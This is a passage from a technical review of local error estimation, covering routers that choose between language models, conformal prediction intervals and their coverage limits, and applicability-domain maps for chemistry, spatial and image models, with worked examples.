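| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| More data, fine-tuning and larger encoder | 69.38% | 1.24 |

After all the changes, the routers were still 13.3 points below a perfect chooser on average. Neighbour lookup with the larger dataset and encoder, but no fine-tuning, gained 0.49 points and also reached 69.38%. It used 750 neighbours, which suggests that broad averages worked better than close matches.

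Closer neighbours might still be useful despite the small gain for neighbour lookup, because extra data brings neighbours only slightly closer in an embedding with many dimensions. Fine-tuning tests this more directly, because it can rearrange the embedding to put questions with similar outcomes together. It helped more with the large dataset than with the small one, so the questions contained some information that the original embeddings did not separate, though not much that these methods could find.

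#### What a question reveals before anyone answers it

The same results support a more favourable view of neighbour lookup, that it may already use most of what a question reveals about which model will succeed. The remaining differences may appear only when the models try to answer. For example, two models may both know how to solve a long algebra problem, but one drops a minus sign halfway through, and nothing in the question's wording would have indicated which one.

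In its discussion, *The Routing Plateau* leans towards the view that routers converge because they all have the same limited evidence. On this view, they rely on overall strength because the stronger model is the best choice when a question gives little indication of which model will succeed. The paper suggests giving routers part of a model's answer, or the model's confidence after a first attempt.

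The two explanations describe the same router behaviour but differ on whether a better reading of the question would help. Earlier evidence suggests it could help somewhat. The demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* and Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes of hidden layers both helped predict errors before a model had answered. But both results concern one model's errors, and a demand rating that makes a question look harder for every model won't help choose between models. Hidden layers are more promising because each model has its own, but reading them means running every candidate on the question, which loses some of the savings routing is meant to provide.

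## Turning local errors into intervals with coverage guarantees

A developer choosing between models only needs local error estimates that rank them correctly, but someone acting on a prediction often needs to know how large its error could be. A temperature forecast, for example, could come with a range, such as 18 °C plus or minus 2 °C, and the share of such ranges that contain the true temperature. Conformal prediction builds these ranges, called intervals, from recorded errors and guarantees how often they contain the right answer.

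### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data and hold out $n$ cases.
2. Compute the absolute error $e_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$ on each held-out case.
3. Choose a target coverage $1-\alpha$, such as 80%, and let $q$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest error.
4. For a query case $x$, give the interval $f(x) \pm q$.

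Suppose a weather model has nine held-out errors. Five come from lowland stations (0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 degrees) and four from mountain stations (2.0, 3.0, 4.4 and 5.0). For 80% coverage, $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth smallest error, 4.4. Every forecast then gets an interval of plus or minus 4.4 degrees.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out cases and the query case would not change any probabilities. The query case's unknown error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than $q$. The argument works for any model and any pattern of errors, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

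If the rank in step 3 is greater than $n$, the interval is infinite. A finite interval therefore requires at least nine held-out errors for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. Training errors and stale records can't be used because both break exchangeability.

The 80% is an average over all the sets of held-out cases the developer might have collected. Amann (2025) points out in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* that users would prefer a guarantee for the data they actually have. If no two errors are equal, the true coverage has a standard deviation around 80% of 12 percentage points with nine held-out cases and 1.3 points with 999.

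For a classifier, recording each prediction as right or wrong is too coarse for this calculation, since $q$ would always be 0 or 1. The developer can instead use 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the threshold $q$ is 0.8, the output is every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. When the pedestrian model gives a 95% probability that a photograph shows a pedestrian, the output is that one answer. At 60%, the output is both answers, which always includes the right one but doesn't help the user choose between them.

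### Coverage on average

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over query cases. Suppose the weather model makes 1,300 forecasts with 90% intervals, 1,000 for the lowlands and 300 for the mountains. If 990 of the lowland intervals and 180 of the mountain ones contain the true temperature, overall coverage is 1,170 in 1,300, or 90%, but coverage is 99% in the lowlands and 60% in the mountains.

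An ordinary model can produce these percentages. For example, they result if its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree in the lowlands and 3 degrees in the mountains, and every interval extends about 2.5 degrees either side of the prediction.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right 95% of the time overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if higher coverage for older patients made up for it, so a young patient can't rely on the average.

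### Dividing errors by difficulty

A developer can make the intervals local by dividing each error by an estimate of how difficult the case is. If $\sigma(x)$ is the estimated difficulty, $q$ is the same quantile as before, but of the ratios

$$\frac{|y_i - f(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

and the interval for a query case is $f(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

Suppose the difficulty is 1 for lowland stations and 4 for mountain ones. Dividing each error by its station's difficulty changes the mountain errors to 0.5, 0.75, 1.1 and 1.25 and leaves the lowland errors the same. The eighth smallest ratio is 1.2, so lowland forecasts get an interval of 1.2 degrees either way and mountain forecasts get 4.8.

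The overall guarantee still holds if the developer fixes the difficulty formula without using the errors that determine $q$, because the query case and the held-out cases then get their ratios in the same way. The average error of a case's neighbours is a natural choice for $\sigma$, but the developer must then split the error record, using one part for the neighbours and the other for the ratios. CONFINE's intervals lacked this safeguard and often fell short of their 80% target.

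In *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014) used two other measures of difficulty, neither of which uses the model's past errors. One is the total distance to the k nearest training cases, divided by the median of that total over the training cases. The other is the standard deviation of the neighbours' right answers, scaled in the same way. They added a constant of 0.5 to keep the estimated difficulty from coming close to zero.

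Their model was itself a weighted average of neighbours' answers, so both measures suited it well. The table shows the median full width of the intervals for two of their six datasets. The house prices are in thousands of dollars and have a range of 45. The ages of abalone, a shellfish, have a range of 28.

| Difficulty measure | House prices, 90% | House prices, 99% | Abalone age, 90% | Abalone age, 99% |
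|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 38.8 | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| Distance to neighbours | 11.6 | 30.4 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Spread of neighbours' answers | 11.1 | 36.7 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Both | 10.7 | 28.9 | 5.9 | 14.0 |

In every row, the share of intervals that missed the right answer was close to the intended 10% or 1%, so the methods had similar overall coverage but differed in width. Without a difficulty measure, the 99% interval for a house price typically spanned 86% of the full price range, which is too wide to be of much use.

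### Weighting errors by closeness

The other approach keeps the errors as they are but gives more weight to those from cases near the query case. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, introduced this approach. Let $w_i$ be the weight of held-out case $i$, for example $\exp(-d(x,x_i)/h)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The query case counts as one more case, with weight 1 and an infinite error. The local threshold $q(x)$ is then the smallest $t$ for which

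$$\sum_{i:\,e_i \le t} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Bigr).$$

Suppose stations on the same terrain as the query case get a weight of 1 and the others 0.05. For a lowland forecast, the total weight is 6.2, and 80% of that is 4.96. The five lowland errors have a combined weight of 5, so the threshold is the largest of them, 1.2. For a mountain forecast, the total is 5.25, 80% of it is 4.2, and the threshold is 5.0.

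| Method | Lowland interval | Mountain interval |
|---|---|---|
| One width for all | ± 4.4 | ± 4.4 |
| Errors divided by difficulty | ± 1.2 | ± 4.8 |
| Errors weighted by closeness | ± 1.2 | ± 5.0 |

With so few cases, the weighted result is fragile. Raising the weight of distant stations from 0.05 to 0.1 moves the lowland threshold from 1.2 to 3.0. With the original weights and a 90% target, the lowland interval is infinite because the nine errors together have less than 90% of the total weight.

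#### Why simple weighting can lose coverage

Simple weighting has no overall guarantee. Guan proves that its coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the target, using an example like this one. Half of all cases come from a town, where the model is always exactly right. The rest come equally from five villages, where its errors vary. Each village is 1 km from the town and more than 1 km from every other village, and every case within 1 km of the query case gets the same weight.

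A village query case then draws on the town's cases, which are 50% of the total, and its own village's, which are 10%. Five-sixths of the errors in its neighbourhood are therefore zero, so an 80% interval has zero width and never contains the query case's error. Town query cases are always covered, so the overall coverage is 50% instead of 80%. In more dimensions, more villages fit around the town, which makes the shortfall worse.

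To correct this, Guan adjusts the level of the quantile. The procedure treats each case in turn as the query case, finds the share of cases whose errors fall within their own local thresholds, and raises or lowers the level until that share reaches the target. In the town example, the level has to rise from 80% to about 93%. This restores overall coverage to 80%, but coverage is 100% in the town and 60% in the villages.

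#### A random centre

In *Conformal prediction with local weights*, Hore and Barber (2023) restore the guarantee differently, by picking a random point near the query case and measuring closeness from that point instead of from the query case.

This works because of an earlier result that the coverage guarantee survives a known change in the inputs if the stored errors are reweighted to match it. If a developer knows that mountain forecasts will be twice as common relative to lowland ones as they are in the record, for example, mountain errors should get twice the weight. The random point creates a known change. Given where the point landed, the query case is more likely to be near it, in proportion to the same closeness weights that the stored errors receive. But in the town example, a village query case is always at the centre of a neighbourhood made up mostly of town cases, so its neighbours'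 errors don't represent its own.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, treat the standard, weighted and randomised methods as versions of one approach, which reveals part of the information about the data and assigns probabilities to the rest. The randomised methods can give different intervals when run twice on the same query case.

Hore and Barber compared the three weighted methods on artificial data with a single input, 2,000 held-out cases and a 90% target. Guan's corrected version and the randomised one kept their overall coverage at every bandwidth, while simple weighting's coverage was above or below 90% depending on the bandwidth. With a small bandwidth, all three methods' intervals varied in width with the noise but were too wide at the edges of the data, where there were few cases. The randomised method kept local coverage more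 even there than Guan's. With a large bandwidth, all three gave nearly the same width everywhere.

#### How much weighting helps

Guan measured overall coverage and interval width on four real datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. The table shows average widths, excluding cases for which any method gave an infinite interval. The methods in the last two columns start from quantile regression, in which a network learns to predict an upper and a lower limit for each case. Conformal prediction then corrects those limits.

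| Dataset | One width | Weighted | Quantile regression | Quantile regression, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein data (CASP) | 3.03 | 2.82 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| Concrete | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Facebook, variant 1 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Facebook, variant 2 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Weighting cut the width by about 41% on the Facebook data and by 3% to 7% on the other two. It made almost no difference to quantile regression, whose limits already varied from case to case. As with a classifier's confidence, neighbours' errors help only if they add information to the model's own estimate of uncertainty. In an artificial example, they did so at the edges of the data, where the noise jumped suddenly and the network had trouble learning the limits, and weighting narrowed the intervals there.

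The bandwidth has to suit the amount of data. In one simulation, the smallest bandwidth gave 29% of cases an infinite interval, compared with 1% for the bandwidth chosen by Guan's tuning procedure. An infinite interval can be a useful warning that the record has nothing similar to the query case, and Guan leaves users to decide whether infinite intervals are a fault.

### What no method can guarantee

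When exact inputs don't repeat, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every possible input, with no assumptions about the data, must give intervals of infinite average width at almost every input. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving this, which makes the ideal guarantee impossible to achieve with useful intervals.

The reason is that the record can't rule out a sudden jump in the right answers. A region around the query case can be so small that the record almost certainly contains no case from it, so the record would look the same whether the right answers there were near 20 or near a million. A method with 90% coverage in both situations must give an interval that includes a million at least 90% of the time, and the same is true for any other number.

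Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases, including groups that nobody has thought of. An easy way to achieve this is to aim for an overall miss rate of $\alpha\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that means 99.5% intervals. Even if every miss fell in a single group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate would be 0.5/10, or 5%.

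Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this. Roughly, the right answers might depend on the input so irregularly that some group of inputs contains nearly all the misses, and the method has to work for every group, including that one.

A 99.5% interval is wider than a 95% one, and how much wider depends on how often large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, it is only 43% wider, but it can be many times wider if a few errors are enormous. A 99.5% interval also requires at least 199 held-out cases, compared with 19 for a 95% interval.

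Similar limits apply to the local error rate. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that informative intervals for a conditional mean are impossible without assumptions, and the expected error at a point is a conditional mean. So the record alone can't provide useful guaranteed bounds on a model's error probability at a single point. The bounds from Banerjee and Sarkar and from Burt and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that errors change gradually with distance.

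#### Guarantees for pre-set groups

Coverage can still be guaranteed within groups fixed in advance. If a developer calibrates lowland and mountain forecasts separately, with at least nine held-out errors for each, the intervals can have 90% coverage in each group. When groups overlap, as "mountain" and "winter" do, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the query case.

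The groups must be chosen without using the errors that set the thresholds. If a developer searches the record for a group with a high error rate, that rate will tend to be high partly by chance, so calibrating the group requires fresh held-out cases.

#### Guarantees near a point

The groups can also be all balls of a certain size, where a ball contains every case within some distance of a central point. This choice comes closest to guaranteeing coverage for cases similar to the query case, but the data needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

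Barber and colleagues show that if the dimension is at least $2n+1$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases, covering all balls is no easier than covering all groups. This rules out any useful guarantee for a 512-dimensional embedding with 255 or fewer labelled cases. Their positive result requires the dimension plus one to be well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $\delta$ is the minimum share of cases a ball contains and $n$ now counts only held-out cases. For $\delta = 0.1$, the two quantities are equal at about a million held-out cases in 512 dimensions and about 5,000 in six. That is another argument for a short list of well-chosen descriptors, although a ball with 10% of the cases isn't very local in six dimensions.

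Hore and Barber give a bound for smaller balls. Suppose cases are spread evenly within a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, and their method weights equally all cases within a distance $h$ of the random point. Coverage in the ball is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{2h}{r}\right)^{d}\right].$$

The bracket accounts for random points that land near the edge of the ball, where the method also uses errors from outside it. If $h$ is a twentieth of $r$, a 90% target guarantees at least 80% coverage in one dimension, 71% in two, and 2% in 20.

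A smaller $h$ improves the bound but leaves fewer cases to use. Guaranteeing 85% coverage while still expecting nine cases within distance $h$ requires about 360 held-out cases in the ball in one dimension and about 56,000 in two. These are worst-case figures, and actual coverage can be much better when errors change smoothly.

### When the embedding is poor

The overall guarantees all hold even when the embedding is poor. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the extreme case of a score that is the same for every example. The resulting interval contains every possible number, so it always includes the right answer. They conclude that a badly chosen score can make intervals useless but never misleading.

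That is true on average but too reassuring about individual cases. The table again uses the 1,300 weather forecasts, whose errors are three times as large in the mountains as in the lowlands. All three sets of intervals have 90% coverage overall.

| Difficulty estimate | Lowland interval | Lowland coverage | Mountain interval | Mountain coverage | Average ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | ± 2.5 | 99% | ± 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
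| Three times as high in the mountains | ± 1.6 | 90% | ± 4.9 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Half as high in the mountains | ± 4.7 | 100% | ± 2.4 | 57% | 4.2 |

An embedding that ignores altitude produces the results in the first row, because every query case gets much the same mixture of neighbours. The third row could arise if the developer measured difficulty by distance and the mountains had the denser network of stations. Mountain forecasts would then get the narrower intervals because they have close neighbours, although the model is worst there. Those intervals would mislead anyone who trusted them, even though the overall guarantee held exactly.

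Average width is also a poor measure of whether local adjustment has worked. Between the first and second rows, mountain coverage rises from 60% to 90%, but average width falls by only about 5%. The small reductions in width on Guan's protein and concrete data could therefore have come with large improvements in local coverage or with no improvement.

If distances in the embedding are unrelated to errors, the closest cases are in effect a random sample of the record. With 19 equally weighted neighbours, a 90% target and normally distributed errors, the widths would vary by roughly a fifth from one query case to another by chance alone. A user could easily mistake that variation for information about risk. The variation also makes the intervals slightly wider on average. In Guan's simulation with constant noise, where there were no local differences in error to find, the average width rose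 only from 3.81 to 3.86.

A developer can check for this by giving every case in a fresh labelled set the same interval width, sorting the cases by estimated difficulty, and comparing coverage in the easiest and hardest fifths. If the estimate is informative, the single width will cover far more than 90% of the easiest cases and far fewer of the hardest. If coverage is about 90% in both, the difficulty estimate adds nothing, and the developer might as well use one width for all cases.

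## Mapping where predictions are reliable

A developer can map a model's reliability by estimating its local error for every possible input, not only for query cases as they arrive. Locations on the map can be places on the ground, chemical structures or points in an embedding. The developer can then decide where to use the model, or where to collect more data, before there are any query cases.

A map of the pedestrian model would need at least three kinds of region. The record contains many daytime photographs, on which the model makes few errors, and many night photographs, on which half of its answers are wrong. It contains no photographs of blizzards. A boundary drawn around the recorded cases would exclude only the blizzards. It would include the night photographs as reliable, so the map would miss the model's worst known weakness.

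### A radius for each training compound

Many applicability-domain methods in chemistry draw boundaries of this kind. The classical neighbour method sets one distance limit for all compounds, which suits data of even density. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, instead give every training compound its own radius:

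1. For each training compound, compute the average distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of these averages, and set a reference distance of $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$, a common cut-off for outliers.
3. For each compound, find all the others within the reference distance. The compound's radius is its average distance to them.
4. If a compound has no others within the reference distance, give it the smallest radius found for any other compound.
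5. Accept a new compound if it lies within the radius of at least one training compound.

The number of training compounds whose radius covers the new one serves as a rough measure of reliability.

Isolated compounds get a small radius, but compounds in thinly populated regions can get a large one. Suppose the reference distance is 1. A compound with four neighbours at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and no others within that distance, gets a radius of 0.35. A compound whose only neighbour is at 0.9 gets a radius of 0.9. The second compound covers much more space with much less evidence, and only the count of covering compounds shows this.

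To choose k, Sahigara and colleagues repeatedly split the training data at random and look for a value that keeps a large and stable share of compounds inside the domain, without considering the model's errors. They report that the results depend little on k unless it is very small, and that the cube root of the number of training compounds is usually good enough.

One test of the method used a neural network that predicts how strongly chemicals build up in fish, with 378 training compounds and 95 test compounds. With k = 15, the domain kept 91 of the 95 test compounds, and the share of variation that the model explained rose only from 0.797 to 0.803. One density method reached 0.831 but kept just 66 compounds.

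Six of the 95 predictions were off by more than twice the model's standard error. The domain excluded only one of the six. The other five errors were on compounds close to the training data, where a map based on distance and density can't reveal them.

### Shrinking the radius where the model is unreliable

Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, add the model's record to this method. Their reliability-density neighbourhood (RDN) multiplies each training compound's radius by

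$$W_i = (1 - s_i)\,a_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is the ensemble spread, the standard deviation of the probabilities that several versions of the model give for compound $i$. The agreement $a_i$ is the share of those versions that classify the compound correctly. In their example, a spread of 0.70 and an agreement of 0.35 give 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the compound keeps 10.5% of its radius. With a spread of 0.01 and an agreement of 0.99, it keeps 98%. (The first example is only arithmetic. The spread of ten probabilities can't exceed about 0.53.)

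Spread alone would miss the most dangerous errors, where all ten versions confidently give the same wrong answer. The spread is then close to 0, which makes the prediction for that compound look reliable. But agreement with the correct answer is 0, so the radius shrinks to 0 and can leave a gap in the map.

A hole opens only if no neighbouring compound covers the same space, because one covering compound is enough for acceptance. Aniceto and colleagues also tried requiring 2 to 30, but found no benefit.

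They gradually enlarge the covered region by raising k from 1 to 65, and record the k at which it first reaches each new compound. Predictions should be most reliable for compounds covered early. With the original radii, the region covered more than half of the compounds by k = 2 or 3, so they cut the radii to a third for k up to 30 and to a half for k from 31 to 40.

The agreement is probably too high, because each version of the model trained on more than half of the compounds that it then helped grade.

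#### Choosing descriptors with ReliefF

The shape of the map depends on the descriptors used to measure distance. Aniceto and colleagues tested this on a decision tree that predicts whether a compound is a substrate of P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps many drugs out of cells. They trained the tree on 60% of the data and split the rest equally between validation and test sets. The tree was right on 69.1% of the validation compounds.

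When the original density method used the descriptors that the tree had been built on, which were the obvious choice, the region it marked as most reliable was no more reliable than average. This region, covered in the method's first step, contained 91.8% of the validation compounds. The tree's accuracy on them was 68.5%, slightly below its overall accuracy.

ReliefF chooses descriptors by comparing each compound with its nearest neighbours. A descriptor's score rises if its value differs between a compound and its neighbours of the other class, and falls if it differs between the compound and its neighbours of the same class. A descriptor unrelated to the class differs about as much in both comparisons, so its score stays near zero.

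Using the 20 highest-scoring of the 334 descriptors, RDN covered about 62% of the validation compounds in its first step, compared with about 80% when it used all 334. Accuracy improved by only around one percentage point, and according to the paper, this gain may be specific to this dataset.

Because ReliefF was run on the chemical classes, it picked descriptors that separate substrates from other compounds, but a map of errors needs descriptors that separate correct predictions from wrong ones. To find those, a developer could run ReliefF on held-out cases, with correct and wrong predictions as the two classes, although the descriptor scores would be noisy if the model made few errors.

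#### What the P-glycoprotein map revealed

With the smaller steps, accuracy on the validation and test sets rose and fell at about the same points on the map. The 18 molecules in the most reliable region were very different from each other, with a median Tanimoto distance of 0.89. The model was therefore reliable in several small areas scattered through the data, which a single boundary around a central point could not have described.

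Accuracy dropped sharply once the map covered about 15% of the compounds. Aniceto and colleagues traced the drop to four compounds in a sparse region, three of which the tree had misclassified. This is weak evidence that predictions are unreliable in that region. With an error rate of about 31%, the tree would misclassify at least three of any four compounds about 9% of the time, and a map with many steps gives many chances for that to happen. The similar pattern in the second set is better evidence.

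They also found that compounds outside the range of the training data at the tree's branches did not account for its errors. The tree was right on 72.6% of the 62 test compounds outside the range and on 67.7% of those inside it.

The drug pemirolast is the clearest example of why recorded errors are useful. Its ensemble spread was only 0.03, which suggested a very reliable prediction, but the prediction was consistently wrong. RDN didn't cover pemirolast until it had covered about 70% of the data.

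#### Comparison with ensemble spread and density

Aniceto and colleagues then compared four maps on P-glycoprotein and two larger datasets. One covers the Ames test, which detects chemicals that cause mutations, and the other covers chemicals that inhibit CYP450 enzymes, which break down drugs. They designed a score that compares how accuracy changes across the map in two fresh sets. A map gets a higher, and therefore worse, score if accuracy doesn't fall as the covered region grows or if accuracy changes differently in the two sets.

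| Dataset | RDN | Ensemble spread | Each compound's own radius | Overall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-glycoprotein | 4.40 | 2.79 | 6.82 | 8.14 |
| Ames test | 1.29 | 1.92 | 4.48 | 9.26 |
| CYP450 | 1.01 | 2.85 | 7.84 | 13.00 |

Ensemble spread did better on P-glycoprotein, where the data were scarce and noisy, and RDN did better on the other two. The comparison favours RDN somewhat, because the same team designed both the method and the score. The team doesn't claim RDN is always better, and recommends testing several methods on each model.

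The density map did worst on all three datasets. The paper introduces it as an example of a map whose ordering can reverse on new data, so that accuracy rises in one set over a stretch where it should fall. The detailed results on P-glycoprotein are milder, since the two sets gave curves with different slopes but accuracy still tended to fall as density did. This was also a weak version of a density map, because it measured density only along the first principal component, the direction in which the descriptors vary most. Compounds far apart in every other direction can have the same density on such a map.

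### OPERA: the neighbours' accuracy beside a domain check

The US Environmental Protection Agency shows users its models' errors on similar chemicals. *OPERA models for predicting physicochemical properties and environmental fate endpoints* (Mansouri, Grulke and colleagues, 2018) describes 13 models that predict properties such as melting point and solubility in water. The agency used them to publish predictions for about 750,000 chemicals. Each prediction comes with three measures of reliability.

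The first is a global check based on leverage. For a new chemical with descriptors $x$, the leverage is $x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$, where $X$ holds the training chemicals' descriptors. Leverage grows with the chemical's distance from the centre of the training data, relative to the data's spread in each direction. With $p$ descriptors and $n$ training chemicals, a chemical is outside the global domain if its leverage exceeds $3p/n$, which is three times the average leverage in the training set.

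The second is a local index from 0 to 1 that reflects how similar the chemical is to its five nearest neighbours. It can detect gaps inside the data that the leverage check misses. Mansouri and colleagues suggest reading the two together:

| Global check | Local index | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Below 0.4 | Possibly unreliable |
| Outside | 0.4 to 0.6 | At the edge of the data, average reliability |
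| Outside | Above 0.6 | Can be trusted |
| Inside | 0.4 to 0.6 | In a gap in the data, use with caution |
| Inside | Above 0.6 | Reliable |

The third measure, the confidence index, is a local error estimate based on how accurate the model was on the five nearest neighbours, with more weight on the closer ones. The OPERA models predict with a weighted average of neighbours' measurements, so the program can calculate a leave-one-out error without retraining, by ignoring a chemical's own measurement when it predicts that chemical. These errors may still be slightly too low, because the descriptors were chosen using the same measurements.

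Two chemicals illustrate the measures in the model for logP, which describes how a substance divides between an oily solvent and water. For Irganox 1010, the local index is 0.11 and the confidence index is 0.2, so a user should not rely on the predicted logP of 7.25. The database once listed a measured value of 1.3, which the team removed as an outlier. For BDE-150, a flame retardant, the global check alone would reject the prediction, but the local index is 0.62 and the confidence index is 0.78, and the team considers the prediction acceptable. BDE-150 isn't among the nine related flame retardants for which the team lists new measurements, so this example doesn't test the measures.

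OPERA's reports also list up to five neighbours with their measured and predicted values. A chemist can therefore see whether a low confidence index comes from one poorly predicted neighbour or all of them, and whether the neighbours are relevant. Other methods combine similar information into a single assessment of reliability. For example, *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018) describes a method that uses six measures, including the prediction error on the nearest 5% of the training compounds.

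### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on measurements from a few hundred sites and then use it to fill in a map of a continent. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposes also publishing a map of the model's area of applicability, which it defines as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average.

They first put all the inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, on the same scale and multiply each by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a place $k$ is then

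$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar d},$$

where $d(k,i)$ is the distance from $k$ to training site $i$ in these inputs, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training sites. Two places on opposite sides of a continent can have an index near 0 if their climates match.

The limit on the index comes from cross-validation. For each training site, the method measures the distance to the nearest site in a different fold, since that is the closest data the model had when it was tested there. The method then excludes places that are more dissimilar than nearly all the training sites were during testing.

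To choose the limit, Meyer and Pebesma ran 972 simulations with invented quantities across Europe, so they knew the true value everywhere. The 95th percentile of the training sites' indices worked best. With this limit, the average difference between the true error inside the area and the cross-validation error was 0.002.

In one simulation with 50 training sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the index and the size of the true error was 0.71, but only 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of predictions among the model's decision trees had quite a different pattern from the errors.

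The area also depends on how the developer cross-validates. In another simulation, 500 sites lay in 50 tight clusters. Random folds put near neighbours in both training and test data, which gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. Publishing the low error with the large area would mislead readers.

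#### Revisions to the method

Meyer and Pebesma called their method a first attempt and listed its weak points. All the simulations had a similar design, and the inputs fully determined the simulated quantities, so gaps in the data caused most of the errors. Where the inputs explain the quantity being predicted poorly, the index will be a worse guide to error. They also noted that a place near one isolated training site gets the same index as a place surrounded by sites at the same distance.

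The version published in 2021 changed the limit. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for checking spatial models, gives the new limit as the third quartile of the training sites' indices plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. Sahigara and colleagues used the same cut-off for outliers. The old limit, the 95th percentile, put 5% of the training sites outside it by definition, while the new one excludes only those that are unusually isolated.

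Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, including Meyer, addressed the problem of isolated sites in *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2025) by counting how many training sites lie within the limit of each place. They call this count the local point density. A place with a count of 0 is outside the area of applicability.

They tested the count on an invented quantity across Europe with 100 training sites. In each test, they used cross-validation to learn how error varied with the index or the count, then compared the predicted errors with the true ones inside the area. The table shows the share of variation explained.

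| Training sites | Dissimilarity index | Local point density |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| In clusters | 0.40 | 0.71 |

In the clustered test, the count still greatly overestimated the error in some places. When Schumacher and colleagues applied the count to a map of plant species in South America, it showed that predictions for the western Amazon may be unreliable, which the index had not shown. Most places there resembled at least one training site, but only a few.

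The boundary still doesn't depend on where the model was wrong. The developer uses cross-validation errors only to relate them to the index or the count, and places with the same count get the same error forecast. If the model fails in wetlands but has many wetland sites in its training data, the map will show its predictions there as reliable.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that computes the index, the area and the count, and can process large maps in tiles. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) used the area to judge how far a model of old-growth forest could be applied across the Carpathian Mountains. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) found that cross-validation accuracy matched a map's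 true accuracy better when predictions were limited to the area.

### Mapping a neural network's embedding

O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, built a map of failures from a neural network's own embedding. They wanted to predict how well an image classifier would do on a new, unlabelled collection of images. Their method has four steps:

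1. Run the classifier on labelled test images, and record each image's embedding from just before the output layer and whether the classifier was right.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the embedding. Each question in the tree asks whether one of the embedding's numbers is above or below some value, so each leaf of the tree is a region of the embedding.
3. Draw a box around the test images in each leaf, from the lowest to the highest value of every number used to reach that leaf. The share of failures among these images is the leaf's failure probability.
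4. Send each new image down the tree. If it falls inside the leaf's box, it gets the leaf's failure probability. Otherwise its outcome is "unknown".

The forecast for the whole collection is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{l} P(\text{failure} \mid l)\,\frac{M_l}{M},$$

where $M_l$ of the $M$ new images fall in the box of leaf $l$. Suppose one leaf has a failure probability of 5% and another 60%. If 600 of 1,000 new photographs fall in the first box, 300 in the second and 100 in neither, the forecast is 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21% failures, with another 10% unknown.

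The tree fits its regions to the outcomes, whereas a neighbour lookup uses a fixed distance. The tree can therefore ignore most of the embedding, which had 1,664 or 4,096 numbers depending on the network. O'Brien and colleagues limited the tree to ten splits on any path, so each region constrains at most ten numbers. An unfamiliar image that differs from tested images only in the remaining numbers will still count as tested.

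The failure probabilities also come from the images used to fit the tree. Fitting the tree selects splits that separate failures from successes in those images, so its leaves will seem purer than they are, especially those with few images. A developer could avoid this by fitting the tree on half of the record and computing the failure probabilities on the other half.

#### Results and failures under large shifts

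The tests covered pedestrian, melanoma and animal recognition, using three network designs and five external collections, making 15 combinations. The paper reports that the map gave the best forecast of overall performance in 13 of them. However, the rival method needed extra labels that weren't available for the six animal combinations. In the nine where the two could be compared directly, the map's forecast was better in seven.

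For one network and one collection of street scenes, the map forecast 10% failures and 11% unknown outcomes. The true failure rate was 12%. In most combinations of network and collection, the true rate fell between the forecast that left out the unknown images and the forecast that counted them all as failures.

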